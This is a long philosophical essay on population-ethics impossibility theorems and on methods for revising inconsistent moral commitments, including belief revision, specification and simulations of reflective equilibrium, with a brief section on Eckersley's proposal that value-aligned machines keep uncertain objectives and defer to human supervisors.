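Narveson's view avoids these problems because it counts one outcome as better than another only if it is better for somebody. World Z isn't better than A for the 990 extra people, since they have no level of welfare in A to compare it with. But suppose a policy would slightly benefit everyone now alive while creating ten billion people who live in constant agony. As Huemer points out, the same reasoning implies that the policy is no worse for those ten billion, so we would have to call it an improvement.

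Valuing justice, freedom and knowledge as well as welfare doesn't avoid the problem, because the three worlds are alike in those respects. *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* makes the general point that the repugnant conclusion is a problem for every theory on which welfare matters when all else is equal.

### Giving up transitivity

Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have questioned transitivity instead. Without it, someone can hold all three judgments without contradiction: A+ is better than A, Z is better than A+, and A is better than Z. John Broome thinks this is impossible, because he takes transitivity to be part of the meaning of "better than".

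A common objection is that such a person would let others exploit her. Suppose she could pay a small fee to replace one world with another that she considers better. She would pay to replace A with A+, pay again to replace A+ with Z, and pay a third time to replace Z with A. She would then be back where she started, but poorer and willing to make the same trades again. Some philosophers reply that it isn't always rational to choose the better of two options. Huemer answers that any reason they give for this already assumes that transitivity fails.

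Huemer has another argument for transitivity that doesn't involve money. Suppose there are four unrelated goods, numbered 1 to 4, each better than the next, and that good 4 is better than good 1. Compare having goods 1 and 3 with having goods 2 and 4. The first pair seems better, because 1 is better than 2 and 3 is better than 4. But the second pair also seems better, because 2 is better than 3 and 4 is better than 1. So each pair is better than the other, which is absurd. Someone who rejects transitivity must therefore also deny that two unrelated improvements always add up to an improvement.

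Arrhenius has a different reply, which applies directly to his theorem. He argues in other work that we can restate the conditions as claims about what people ought to choose, and that a version of the theorem then follows without transitivity. This version yields a situation in which every available action is wrong, rather than a circular ranking. So someone who gives up transitivity to save the five conditions may face a moral dilemma instead.

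### Leaving some comparisons open

Perhaps some populations can't be ranked against each other. Neither a novel nor a symphony might be better than the other, yet they aren't exactly equal if a slightly improved novel still wouldn't be better than the symphony. In his later work, Parfit used the idea that such comparisons can be imprecise. If A+ and A are only imprecisely comparable, Z can be better than A+ without being better than A.

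This works well against Parfit's original argument, in which nobody in A gains anything. It is less convincing against Huemer's, because a defender must say that A+ isn't better than A even though the original ten people are all better off in A+ and nobody has a bad life. It also doesn't solve Arrhenius's problem. He already allows that some populations can't be compared, and each of his conditions requires one population to be better than another or at least as good. If two populations in one of the six comparisons can't be ranked, the condition behind that comparison is false.

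Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, studied how many comparisons someone would have to leave open. He was concerned with machines that make decisions about people's lives, such as how to allocate medical resources. Engineers usually give such a machine an objective function, a formula that ranks every outcome. He argued that any such formula would violate strong moral intuitions, using several impossibility results, including the theorem in Arrhenius (2000), *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*.

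He didn't think learning the formula from people would help, because their choices between pairs of outcomes would contain the same conflicts. He also thought it irresponsible for designers to adopt one of the disputed conclusions while experts and the public still disagreed. He proposed that machines in these settings should be uncertain about their objectives.

Eckersley proves that at least two comparisons in any such circle must be uncertain. Suppose a machine ranks A+ above A and Z above A+, but has no view about Z and A. By transitivity, Z is better than A, so the machine can't leave that comparison open. The proof assumes that each principle demands a definite ranking, such as "A is better than Z". Someone who claims only that Z is not better than A can keep that claim in full while leaving A's comparisons with both Z and A+ unsettled.

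Eckersley also considers uncertainty expressed as probabilities. Suppose A, A+ and Z have a correct ranking that nobody knows. In every possible ranking, at least one of the following is false: A+ is better than A, Z is better than A+, and A is better than Z. Their probabilities of being false must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one must be 1/3 or more. In a circle of n comparisons, at least one must have at least a 1/n chance of being false, so at least one of the six comparisons in Thomas's proof must have at least a 1/6 chance.

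Eckersley suggests that a machine that has to act under uncertainty could take the action most likely to be best, provided that this action beats the next one by some margin, and otherwise ask a human supervisor. He concedes that any such rule will sometimes violate the principles. The supervisor may not be able to choose any better than the machine, since the difficulty lies in the principles rather than in the machine's understanding of them.

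The two forms of uncertainty also suit different views of morality. Probabilities make most sense if moral commitments are like the surveyors' reports, where one is mistaken and we don't yet know which. If moral commitments are more like the instructions from the firm's two owners, there may be no correct ranking to be uncertain about. In that case it is more accurate to say that people are torn, which is how Eckersley interprets the comparisons that the machine leaves open.

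His proposal is therefore a cautious way to act while the contradiction remains unresolved. It would lose its main advantage if designers averaged the possible rankings into a single score for each outcome, because the machine would then have an objective function again and the impossibility theorems would apply to it.

### What the proofs establish

Arrhenius concludes from his theorem that our considered moral beliefs are inconsistent and that at least one of them must be false. He says this seems to force us to conclude that no moral theory can be justified.

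The last step doesn't follow from the theorem alone. A theory that violates one of the five conditions can be consistent. Ranking populations by total welfare, for example, gives each population a single number, so it can't rank two populations above each other. To show that no theory can be justified, Arrhenius would have to show that a justified theory must satisfy all five conditions. His theorem gives us a reason to doubt that, because it implies that, if his background assumptions are true, at least one of the conditions is false.

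Zuber and colleagues similarly hold that the arguments for the repugnant conclusion are no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, though some of these writers may doubt it on other grounds. Cowie argues in *A New Argument for Moral Error Theory* that such a theorem could help to show that no moral claim is true, but accepts that inconsistency alone shows only that at least one of the principles is false.

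The theorem also covers only a small part of morality. It doesn't cover whether people should keep promises or tell the truth, questions a person could settle without comparing populations of different sizes. Eckersley suspects that similar theorems exist for freedom, knowledge and fairness. This is mostly conjecture so far, although he cites some recent impossibility results about fairness. He thinks researchers have found so many theorems about happiness because economists and philosophers have studied it mathematically for more than a century.

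Arrhenius appeals to "our" considered beliefs, but he doesn't present evidence that particular people accept all five conditions. Most people have probably never considered Non-Elitism or General Non-Extreme Priority. Their other commitments may imply these conditions, but somebody would have to show that.

Many philosophers who know the proofs have revised their commitments in response. Huemer gave up the intuition that A is better than Z, Temkin questioned transitivity, and defenders of critical levels reject benign addition. Each of these positions can be consistent, but the disagreement is evidence that every revision has a serious drawback, since people who understand the proof equally well choose different ones.

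Other people find all five conditions compelling, accept the proof, and can't decide which condition to give up. They are like someone who has proved that at least one of five surveyors' measurements is wrong. She may have good reason to trust each measurement separately, but she can no longer believe that all five are correct.

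## What can be done with an inconsistent set of commitments?

Someone who accepts five principles that can't all be true has to give up or change at least one of them to become consistent. Adding principles wouldn't help, because any set that contains an inconsistent set is itself inconsistent. Whether she can justify choosing one revision over another is an open question.

There are many ways to repair even a simple inconsistency, such as a + b = 4 and a + b = 5. The simplest is to drop one equation. Another is to choose a total as close as possible to both 4 and 5, but the answer depends on how we measure the error. If we add the squared errors, a total of 4 scores 0 + 1 = 1, while a total of 4.5 scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, the lowest possible score. If the first equation counts three times as much as the second, the best total is (3 × 4 + 5)/4 = 4.25.

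If we add the distances without squaring them first, every total from 4 to 5 is equally good, because each step towards one target is an equal step away from the other. But if the first equation counts three times as much, the best total is 4, and the second equation has no effect on it.

We could also restrict each equation to certain circumstances, for example by saying that a + b is 4 on weekdays and 5 at weekends. We then keep both equations, but neither applies every day.

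| Repair | Value of a + b | Moral counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Drop one equation | 4, or 5 | Give up one of the conflicting commitments |
| Minimise the squared errors | 4.5 | Split the difference |
| Minimise the squared errors, weighted 3 to 1 | 4.25 | Split the difference, but favour the weightier claim |
| Minimise the distances | Anything from 4 to 5 | Treat the claims as equal and accept any answer between them |
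| Minimise the distances, weighted 3 to 1 | 4 | Act on the weightier duty alone |
| Restrict each equation | 4 on weekdays, 5 at weekends | Specify when each commitment applies |

These repairs remove the contradiction but leave the values of a and b underdetermined, as they were with a + b = 4 alone.

Splitting the difference between conflicting commitments works only when they concern something that can be divided. Suppose a mother thinks fairness requires her to leave her daughter half of her money, but gratitude requires her to leave two thirds. She can leave 58 per cent. A driver who comes upon an accident on her way to a promised lunch can't compromise in this way. If she helps for five minutes and then drives off, the injured person may die and she may still miss the lunch.

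### Keeping as much as possible

Giving up every commitment would restore consistency, since an empty set contains no contradictions, so logicians usually look for repairs that keep as much as possible. Rescher and Manor's *On inference from inconsistent premisses* (1970) uses maximal consistent subsets for this purpose. A subset is maximal consistent if it is consistent and adding any other member of the original set would make it inconsistent.

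Suppose the driver accepts three claims without qualification:

1. She ought to go to the lunch she promised to attend.
2. She ought to stay and prevent further harm to the injured.
3. She can't do both.

If she also accepts agglomeration and "ought implies can", the three claims are inconsistent. With those two principles held fixed, the claims have three maximal consistent subsets, each of which leaves out one claim. But claim 3 is a fact about time and distance, and it stays true even if she gives it up. She therefore has to drop either the duty to go to lunch or the duty to help.

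Rescher and Manor defined several ways to draw conclusions from an inconsistent set. A weak consequence follows from at least one maximal consistent subset. Both "the driver ought to go to lunch" and "the driver ought to help" are weak consequences, so this standard doesn't remove the conflict. An inevitable consequence follows from every maximal consistent subset. If the facts are fixed, one inevitable consequence is that the driver ought to do at least one of the two things. Brink takes this view of Sophie's duty to her children, and it may be right when the claims are equal. But it would allow the driver to go to lunch and leave injured people in the road.

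Rescher and Manor considered weak consequences too broad and inevitable consequences too narrow. They proposed preferring some of the maximal consistent subsets and accepting whatever follows from every preferred one. The driver then needs a reason to prefer one subset to the other.

The most influential formal theory of such preferences is the AGM theory of belief revision, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the theory grew partly out of work by Alchourrón and Makinson on changes in legal codes. Legislators face a similar problem, because repealing a rule achieves nothing if the remaining rules still imply it.

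In the AGM theory, a person removes a belief by finding the largest sets of their beliefs that don't imply it, selecting the best of these sets, and keeping only the beliefs found in all the selected sets. In 1988 Gärdenfors and Makinson added a way to make the selection by ranking beliefs by entrenchment, so that the least entrenched are given up first. A belief can't be more entrenched than anything it implies, since nobody can give up a consequence and consistently keep the belief.

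If claim 3 is the driver's most entrenched belief and claim 1 the least, she should give up the belief that she ought to go to lunch. But suppose she also believes that people must always keep their promises. Since she promised to go, this principle still implies that she ought to. She therefore has to give up the principle as well, although it may never cause a conflict on any other day.

Gärdenfors proposed that beliefs are more entrenched if they explain more, so scientists should usually give up a single factual claim rather than a law of nature. Applied to morality, this would favour general principles over judgments about cases. But people often reject a moral principle because of one case, and they don't seem irrational for doing so. Using entrenchment in ethics therefore requires a different account of what makes one commitment more entrenched than another.

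To repair a set of commitments, we also need to know which ones the person holds in their own right and which she holds only because of others. Suppose Ann and Beth both think that they ought to keep their promises and that they ought to visit their aunt on Sunday. Ann thinks she ought to visit only because she promised, while Beth thinks she would owe her aunt a visit anyway. If both gave up the duty to keep promises, Beth would still have a reason to visit, but Ann would not. A list of everything a person's commitments imply would be useless when they are inconsistent, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction.

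### Weakening commitments instead of dropping them

The driver can keep her respect for promises and give up only the belief that they always bind her. If she treats both duties as prima facie duties, as Ross did, either can give way to the other, so they no longer contradict each other.

Beauchamp argues in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms* that weighing duties case by case need not give arbitrary results. Both ethics and law need judgment to resolve conflicts between principles, he says, and a judgment isn't arbitrary as long as the person stays within the demands of the principles, even when one overrides another. But the driver would be acting on a principle whether she went to lunch or stayed. Beauchamp's condition rules out going home to watch television, but it doesn't show which of the two duties should prevail. He adds that such judgments depend on character and moral insight,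 which is plausible but makes them hard for anyone else to check.

Another option is to make the commitments more specific. Richardson (1990), in *Specifying norms as a way to resolve concrete ethical problems*, proposed that people can often resolve a conflict by adding details to a norm, such as when, where, how or to whom it applies. The driver might replace "keep your promises" with "keep your promises, unless keeping one would leave an injured person without help". She then has no duty to go to lunch, and she doesn't need to weigh the two commitments the next time a similar case comes up. Paulo (2016), in *Specifying Specification*, describes this as a highly acclaimed way to keep ethical theories stable as people develop them and apply them to cases.

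However, she could have removed the contradiction equally well by writing "help the injured, unless you have promised to be somewhere else". Specification therefore needs a test other than consistency to decide which version is better. A natural test is how well each version fits with her other commitments, such as her reasons for thinking that promises matter.

In *A Variable Occurrence-Centric Framework for Inconsistency Handling*, Salhi (2025) studies a similar repair in formal logic. Suppose one laboratory reports that a patient has a high temperature and another reports that he doesn't. If the first uses a threshold of 39°C and the second uses 40°C, both reports can be true. Salhi's method keeps every statement but lets the same term stand for different things in different places.

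Without a limit, this method would remove every contradiction. One could read *a* differently in the two equations and declare both true. Salhi therefore allows a repair to separate two uses of a term only if treating them as the same would bring back the contradiction. Even with this limit, the repair works for the laboratories only because they use different thresholds. If two people mean the same thing by "wrong" and disagree about whether a lie is wrong, giving each a separate word hides the disagreement.

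### The smallest revision

One way to choose among these repairs is to make the smallest change, measured by how many intuitions a person has to give up and how strong they are. Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, describes this as the usual method in ethics, but he thinks it is a mistake. The easiest way to see why is to try the method on one of his examples.

Most people think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to avoid muddying their clothes, but not seriously wrong to refuse to donate to famine relief. They also think the duty to help doesn't depend on how conspicuous someone's suffering is. Peter Unger argued that people judge the two cases differently because the child's suffering is more conspicuous. If he is right, and nothing else justifies the difference, the three judgments can't all be true.

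Giving up any one of the commitments would restore consistency, so counting how many are given up doesn't help us choose among them. Peter Singer and Unger give up the judgment about famine relief. But according to Huemer, their view implies that failing to give away almost all of one's wealth is morally comparable to murder. Accepting that would require many further revisions, so giving up this one judgment may change more of our moral views than giving up any of the other commitments.

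The count also depends on how people divide up their commitments. "Do not injure people" is one commitment, but "do not burn people", "do not poison people" and "do not stab people" are three. A person could make almost any revision look small by combining the principles she wants to give up and splitting the ones she wants to keep. Weighting each commitment by the strength of the intuition behind it would help only if she could divide that strength among the parts when she splits a commitment.

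Huemer objects that the method gives strong intuitions too much weight. He proposes discounting intuitions that favour the person who has them or the practices of her society, or that would have helped our ancestors to reproduce. A strong intuition may then count for little, and the best repair may be far from common sense.

Huemer also thinks agreement among intuitions can make up for their unreliability. Suppose a detective questions six witnesses separately about a getaway car. Two give the same number plate, and the other four give four different ones. At least four are wrong, but the two who agree are probably right. If all six had guessed at random, the chance of any two giving the same wrong number would be about one in 145 million. Huemer argues that, in the same way, if a third of our intuitions fit together and no other group of nearly that size does, that third is probably roughly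 accurate.

The detective can rely on this reasoning because the witnesses hadn't talked to one another. Moral intuitions are less independent, since people in the same society have similar upbringings and all humans share an evolutionary history. Huemer's screening for bias is meant to deal with this, though it works only for biases we can identify. His argument also requires one group of intuitions to be clearly larger than the others. In the mere addition argument, giving up any one of the four commitments leaves a consistent group of three, so we can't choose between the groups by size.

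Huemer gives special weight to what he calls formal intuitions, which place limits on moral theories without calling anything good or bad. Transitivity is one example. Another is that if it is wrong to do one thing and wrong to do another, it is wrong to do both. He uses this principle against the common view that it is sometimes wrong to harm one person even to give another a slightly greater benefit. Suppose two actions would affect Paul and Rita as follows:

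| What the agent does | Effect on Paul | Effect on Rita |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 only | −1 | +2 |
| Action 2 only | +2 | −1 |
| Both actions | +1 | +1 |

If both actions harm people in the forbidden way, each is wrong, and a formal principle then implies that doing both is wrong. But doing both makes Paul and Rita better off and harms nobody overall. Huemer suggests that it may be best to give up the ban on harming, because the ban is more likely than the formal principle to result from bias.

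The simple version of the formal principle fails in some cases, though. It is wrong for a surgeon to cut a patient open without anaesthetic, and wrong to anaesthetise him for no reason, but it may be right to do both. Huemer also gives a more careful version, on which it is wrong to do both if one action is wrong and the other is wrong given that the agent does the first. The surgeon's case doesn't refute this version. But if the simple version seemed obvious and still needed correcting, formal intuitions can mislead us too. A defender of the ban could also narrow it so that it doesn't forbid a harm that is part of an exchange from which the victim gains. Huemer mentions this kind of reply and leaves it for further study.

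### How hard is it to find the best repair?

Once the driver accepts the facts, she can repair the inconsistency in two ways. Suppose a person has 20 clashes of this kind, each between a different promise and a different duty to prevent harm, and can resolve each one in two ways regardless of how she resolves the others. Her commitments then have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 maximal consistent subsets, each of which is a consistent morality she could choose.

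If the clashes are independent, she can settle them one at a time, which takes 20 decisions instead of a comparison of a million options. The search becomes hard when the same commitment appears in several clashes, because each decision then affects others. For example, if honesty conflicts with ten other commitments, giving up honesty resolves all ten clashes, but keeping it means giving up the other ten commitments. Even if every clash involves only two commitments, finding the smallest number to give up is NP-hard.

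Computer scientists call a more general version of this task weighted maximum satisfiability. Each commitment has a weight, and the aim is to satisfy a set of commitments with the greatest possible total weight. This problem is also NP-hard.

Suppose a computer could instantly answer any question in NP, such as "is there a way to satisfy at least 500 of these 1,000 commitments?" It could find the largest number of commitments that can be satisfied together in about ten questions, by halving the range of possibilities each time. *Complexity of Reasoning with Cardinality Minimality Conditions* (2023) reports that a central problem about revisions that keep as many statements as possible is among the hardest that such a computer could solve with so few questions, even when the statements have a very simple form.

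In *How Hard is it to Revise a Belief Base?*, Nebel (1996) surveyed how hard it is to determine whether a conclusion follows from a revised set of beliefs. He found that the problem is NP-hard for every method of revision whose preferences don't take too much space to write down. It is harder still if a person ranks no belief above another and accepts only what follows from every maximal consistent subset. Even a computer that could instantly test any set for consistency might then have to search an enormous number of subsets to find one that doesn't support the conclusion.

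A complete ranking makes the task much easier. The person starts with her most important commitment and goes down the list, keeping each one that is consistent with those she has already kept. With 1,000 commitments, this takes at most 1,000 consistency tests. Nebel reports that if the commitments are all simple rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then this follows", the time needed grows only with the square of the problem's size.

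But the ranking can't contain ties. Nebel shows that if as few as two commitments can share each rank, the problem becomes hard again, even for these simple rules. Few people could rank all their moral commitments without a tie, and Ross thought that the order of duties changes from case to case. A person can therefore reduce the computation by settling every comparison in advance, but she then has to justify a great many of them.

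Choosing a standard for repairs gives us a best answer to approximate, which the original contradiction lacked. Suppose each commitment requires a person to make at least one of several yes-or-no choices in a certain way. She can take any complete plan and compare it with the plan that makes the opposite choice every time. At least one of the two plans satisfies each commitment, so the better plan must satisfy commitments with at least half of the total weight. This method takes almost no work, but its guarantee is weak, since the other half might include the commitment not to kill anyone.

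### Does a repair change the subject?

A critic could object that none of this solves the original problem. The problem was to satisfy both equations, and a total of 4.5 satisfies neither. Similarly, a person who decides that lying is wrong except to save a life has replaced the rule that lying is always wrong rather than found a way to follow it.

The critic is right if solving the problem means satisfying every original commitment. But people can often change their commitments and keep their purpose. The two surveyors wanted to know how long the rods were, and a corrected report is still about the rods. If the two owners settle on 4.5, they change their instructions but still place an order together, as they wanted.

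Mathematicians faced a similar choice at the start of the twentieth century. It had seemed obvious that for any condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. Bertrand Russell showed that this leads to a contradiction by considering the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If that set is a member of itself, it isn't, and if it isn't, it is. In 1908 Ernst Zermelo replaced the principle with a narrower one, which allows mathematicians to use a condition only to pick out members of a set they already have. They still regard the revised theory as a theory of sets. Huemer observes that the original principle still seems right even to people who know it is false.

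Zermelo's repair succeeded partly because it kept nearly all the mathematics that people wanted from sets. By the same standard, a repaired set of moral commitments is still a morality if it preserves most of what the original commitments were for. Someone who restricts her duty to keep promises can still rely on other people and let them rely on her. If she dropped every commitment that ever conflicted with another, she would be consistent but have little left that anyone would call a morality.

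The objection has more force against repairs to commitments that a person regards as non-negotiable. If Tessman is right about such requirements, someone who lets a large enough benefit outweigh one of them no longer holds the same commitment. Some theories of belief revision protect commitments like these. In Makinson's screened revision, for example, a person never revises her core beliefs and rejects any new claim that contradicts them. But if two of her core commitments contradict each other, she can't restore consistency without revising the core.

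### Do the weights decide the answer in advance?

Another objection is that choosing the weights in a repair amounts to choosing the answer. With weights of 3 to 1, the best compromise between the two equations is 4.25, and with weights of 1 to 9, it is 4.9. By choosing the right weights, we can get any total between 4 and 5. So unless someone has an independent reason for the 3 to 1 weights, citing them is no better than asserting that the answer is 4.25.

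Entrenchment has the same weakness. Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that any way of giving up beliefs that meets their conditions of rationality corresponds to some entrenchment ranking. We can work out the ranking by asking what the person would give up if she had to drop one of two beliefs. So if the driver says she gave up the lunch because it was less entrenched, she may just be restating her choice. *Belief Revision*, an essay on the AGM theory, points out that logic doesn't determine which beliefs to reject and that such rankings could reflect personal preferences.

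The surveyor example shows how weights can have independent support. Suppose that, on rods of known length, the first surveyor's average squared error was a third of the second's. If neither tends to measure too long or too short, and their errors are unrelated, then weighting their measurements 3 to 1 in favor of the first gives the most accurate weighted average. Someone could work out these weights without knowing anything about the rods in dispute.

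Huemer's reasons for discounting biased intuitions are similar. Evidence that an intuition comes from self-interest is a reason to doubt it, but not a reason to believe the opposite. We can therefore give it less weight without first deciding the moral question. This works for Huemer because he believes in moral facts that intuitions can get wrong. He argues that people who deny such facts can only look for the consistent system closest to their existing attitudes. That may be too strict, since someone who learns that she acquired an attitude through manipulation can disown it without believing in moral facts. But she then relies on another of her attitudes, her objection to being manipulated.

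It can also be hard to identify a bias without making a moral judgment. According to Huemer, natural selection would have favoured the belief that people owe much more to their own children than to strangers, whether or not it was true. Many people would say that this belief is correct, and that evolution happened to help us see it. Whether they or Huemer should change their minds depends partly on how plausible the belief is in itself, which is a moral question.

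The exact weights often don't matter. The driver should help on any weighting that treats a serious injury as more important than a lunch, whether the ratio is 2 to 1 or 2,000 to 1. She can also test her weights on cases she didn't have in mind when she chose them. For example, if she ranks promises above injuries to get to lunch, she has to accept the same ranking when she is the injured person.

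These tests rule out weights that people adopt only to get a convenient answer in one case, but several sets of weights may pass. People who disagree about the mere addition argument have applied their principles to many other cases, and they still resolve the inconsistency in different ways.

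## Would longer reflection remove the contradictions?

A mechanical repair needs weights that somebody has to choose. Many philosophers would leave the choice to the person's own reflection. If she kept comparing her principles with her judgments about cases, and changed whichever seemed less credible when they clashed, she might reach consistent commitments that were still recognisably hers. It is less clear that she would reach the same commitments whichever way her thinking went.

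### Reflective equilibrium

Nelson Goodman proposed the method as a way to justify rules of inference, as Beisbart and Brun explain in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (2024). John Rawls later brought it into ethics and named it reflective equilibrium. Suppose a doctor uses it to work out when she may lie:

1. She starts with what Rawls called considered judgments, the ones she makes when she is well informed, calm and has nothing to gain from the answer. She thinks it wrong to tell a patient that a dangerous tumour is harmless, but fine to lie to a friend about a surprise party.
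2. She looks for a principle that fits these judgments. "Never lie" doesn't fit the party, so she tries "never deceive people about things that matter to them".
3. She tests the principle on other cases. It forbids her to tell a terrified patient that his operation will go well when the odds are poor, which she had always thought kind.
4. She changes the principle or the judgment. She could add an exception for comforting people, or decide that the kind lie was wrong.
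5. She repeats these steps until her principles and judgments agree.

If the doctor considers only the principles closest to her initial judgments, she reaches a narrow equilibrium. Rawls and Norman Daniels wanted a wide one, which requires her to also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from other fields, such as psychology. Daniels added that these theories need some independent support. If her only reason for believing that patients always cope well with bad news is her certainty that lying is wrong, the belief gives her principle no extra support.

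The method removes contradictions at step 4, but it doesn't determine which side she should change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls accepted that a person's final principles might depend on the judgments she starts with or on the course of her reflection. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which philosophers considered cases affected which principles they chose, which suggests that principles can depend on such things.

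A person can also reach equilibrium with terrible commitments. Someone who is convinced that random killing is a duty, and never gives this up, could adjust her other beliefs to fit it. Defenders of this method reply that a scientist who refuses to give up creationism can also follow scientific procedure and reach absurd results. The reply is fair, but in making it they concede that a consistent set of commitments may still be a bad one.

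### A formal model

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into rules that a computer can follow. The simulated agent has a set of commitments and a theory, which is a set of principles. The theory must be consistent. The commitments may contain hidden contradictions, though never a sentence together with its own negation. Three measures determine how good the agent's position is:

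- Account measures how closely the theory's implications match the commitments. It falls if the theory contradicts a commitment, fails to imply one, or implies something the agent doesn't accept.
- Systematicity is higher when fewer principles imply more.
- Faithfulness measures how many of the starting commitments survive. Adding new commitments doesn't reduce it.

The overall score is a weighted sum:

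Z = α<sub>A</sub> × account + α<sub>S</sub> × systematicity + α<sub>F</sub> × faithfulness

The weights add up to 1, and in the main examples they are 0.35, 0.55 and 0.1. The computer finds the best theory for the current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and so on until nothing changes.

One set of examples has two general principles, P and Q, and five specific verdicts. The table shows what each principle implies about the verdicts.

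| | Verdict 1 | Verdict 2 | Verdict 3 | Verdict 4 | Verdict 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle P | True | True | True | False | Nothing |
| Principle Q | Nothing | False | True | True | True |

Suppose the agent starts with principle Q and verdicts 1, 2 and 3, which are inconsistent because Q implies that verdict 2 is false. A theory consisting of P alone is exactly as systematic as one consisting of Q alone, and she can revise her commitments to fit either perfectly. But if she adopts P, she gives up only one starting commitment, Q itself, while if she keeps Q, she gives up verdicts 1 and 2. So she adopts P, which removes the contradiction.

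Now suppose she starts with all five verdicts and neither principle. She loses verdicts 4 and 5 if she adopts P, or verdicts 1 and 2 if she adopts Q. The two positions have the same score, so the computer chooses between them at random. The same agent can therefore start with the same commitments and standards and end up in either of two incompatible positions.

Her five verdicts were consistent to begin with. She gave up two of them because keeping them would have required more principles, and systematicity had the most weight here. A person who gave systematicity less weight might reasonably have kept all five.

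Beisbart and colleagues ran the model from 500 random sets of starting commitments. In 95 per cent of the runs, the agent reached a position with the highest possible score, and in three quarters of those her theory and commitments matched perfectly. When they varied the weights instead, the figures were 88 and 65 per cent.

The highest-scoring position is not always consistent. If faithfulness had all the weight, the best position would keep every starting commitment, even those that contradict each other. Beisbart and colleagues accept that how well the method removes inconsistencies depends on the weights, and they leave open who should set them. The objection that choosing the weights means choosing the answer therefore applies here too, but with less force. These weights apply to general virtues of a position rather than to particular commitments, so they are harder to adjust to protect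 one favourite conclusion.

### Do different starting points converge?

Later simulations with the same model used 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments, with two random starting points for each. About half of the 26,000 starting points led to at least one full equilibrium, in which theory and commitments match perfectly and no other position scores higher. Of the starting points that did, 77 per cent led to exactly one. The rest could lead to several, depending on how the computer broke ties.

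Agents who started from different commitments rarely reached the same equilibrium. When each starting point in a pair led to exactly one full equilibrium, the two equilibria were the same in only 27 per cent of cases. But reflection brought the agents closer together. The share of pairs whose commitments were compatible, so that one person could accept both sets without contradiction, rose from 7 to 31 per cent.

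Another test used every possible starting point for each of 30 sets of arguments. In a typical set, 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but only 22 of these equilibria were different. Reflection had ruled out nearly all the combinations of commitments. Yet in all 30 sets, whenever one equilibrium included a sentence, another denied it, so reflection had not settled any question for everybody.

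Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, found even less agreement with a different model. Their agents consider cases one at a time. Each case is a list of answers to yes-or-no questions, and a rule consists of a model case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it.

For example, two people might judge broken promises by four questions: was somebody in danger, was the promise minor, did the person who broke it apologise, and did they give notice? Both start with a model case whose answers are "yes, yes, yes, no", and excuse anyone whose case differs from it in at most one answer. They then come across a minor promise broken with notice and an apology when nobody was in danger ("no, yes, yes, yes"). Both feel that this was acceptable, but it differs from the model case in two answers, so their rule doesn't excuse it.

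Two people could each remove the contradiction by changing one answer in the model case, yet end up with different sets of answers. One adopts "no, yes, yes, no", and the other adopts "yes, yes, yes, yes". Neither has made a mistake. But if somebody then breaks a minor promise when there is no danger, and without giving notice or apologizing, the first person excuses her and the second doesn't.

In the simulations, ten agents who began with different rules usually ended with nearly ten different rules. Agents came close to agreement only if they shared a great deal, including their starting rule, the order in which they considered the cases and how they handled conflicts. Agents with more intuitions generally diverged more, because each conflict between an intuition and a rule was another point where they could make different choices.

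These agents never discussed their conclusions or reopened a case they had already judged, and nothing rewarded them for finding a simple theory. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that when real communities agree, they do so partly because people influence one another. Both models also used largely random starting points. If there are moral facts and people can recognise them to some extent, people's starting points will not be random. The simulations therefore show that the demand for coherence doesn't produce agreement by itself, but not that human beings would fail to agree.

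In Beisbart and colleagues' model, reflection always ends, because there are finitely many positions and the score never falls. Human reflection isn't guaranteed to end. An online comment, *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, points out that a person might keep moving between several positions as she goes back over old arguments, and never reach a final one.

### What an ideal adviser would want

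Some philosophers consider the ideal result of reflection, meaning what a person would want if she knew all the relevant facts and her beliefs and desires were coherent. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. It is natural to say that Fred really wants box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was.

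According to ideal-adviser theories, what is good for a person, or what she ought to do, is whatever this idealised version of her would want for her actual self. She shouldn't simply copy her ideal self, since someone who knew everything would never buy a map but would advise a lost traveller to buy one.

An ideal adviser is coherent by definition, so she has no contradictory commitments. But someone with inconsistent commitments may have several coherent versions of herself to consult. Suppose a woman accepts all three premises of the mere addition argument and also thinks that World A is better than World Z. One coherent version of her accepts the repugnant conclusion, another rejects benign addition, and a third rejects transitivity. Asking what she would want if she were coherent means asking which of these versions she would become, so she still has to work out which commitment to give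 up.

David Sobel raised a further difficulty for full information in 1994, objecting that no single viewpoint can take in every life a person might lead. To compare the life of a nun who has never known anything outside her convent with that of a restless traveller, an adviser needs to know what each is like from the inside. But part of the nun's experience is not knowing what the traveller knows, so nobody can keep both lives in view exactly as they are lived. The adviser could live one life, forget it, live the other, and then recover both sets of memories, but she would still have to judge them from some point of view, and the nun and the traveller might disagree about which memories matter.

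The objection is strongest against theories that require knowledge of every possible life. It is weaker in Fred's case, because his adviser only needs to know where the diamond is. But large moral questions, such as which kinds of lives there should be, are more like the choice between the convent and the road.

### Smith's change of mind

In his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, Michael Smith argued that something is desirable only if every possible agent would want it once her desires were beyond rational criticism. Agreement among actual people would not be enough, because it could be an accident. Even if everybody alive wanted nothing but pleasure, people elsewhere might have wanted something else. He expected that as people became better at critical thinking, moral arguments would bring their beliefs together, and their desires would follow.

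In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) calls his earlier attempt to establish this a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who have both reached reflective equilibrium. Each has considered the other's premises and found satisfactory grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, who judges actions by principles that people could reasonably accept.

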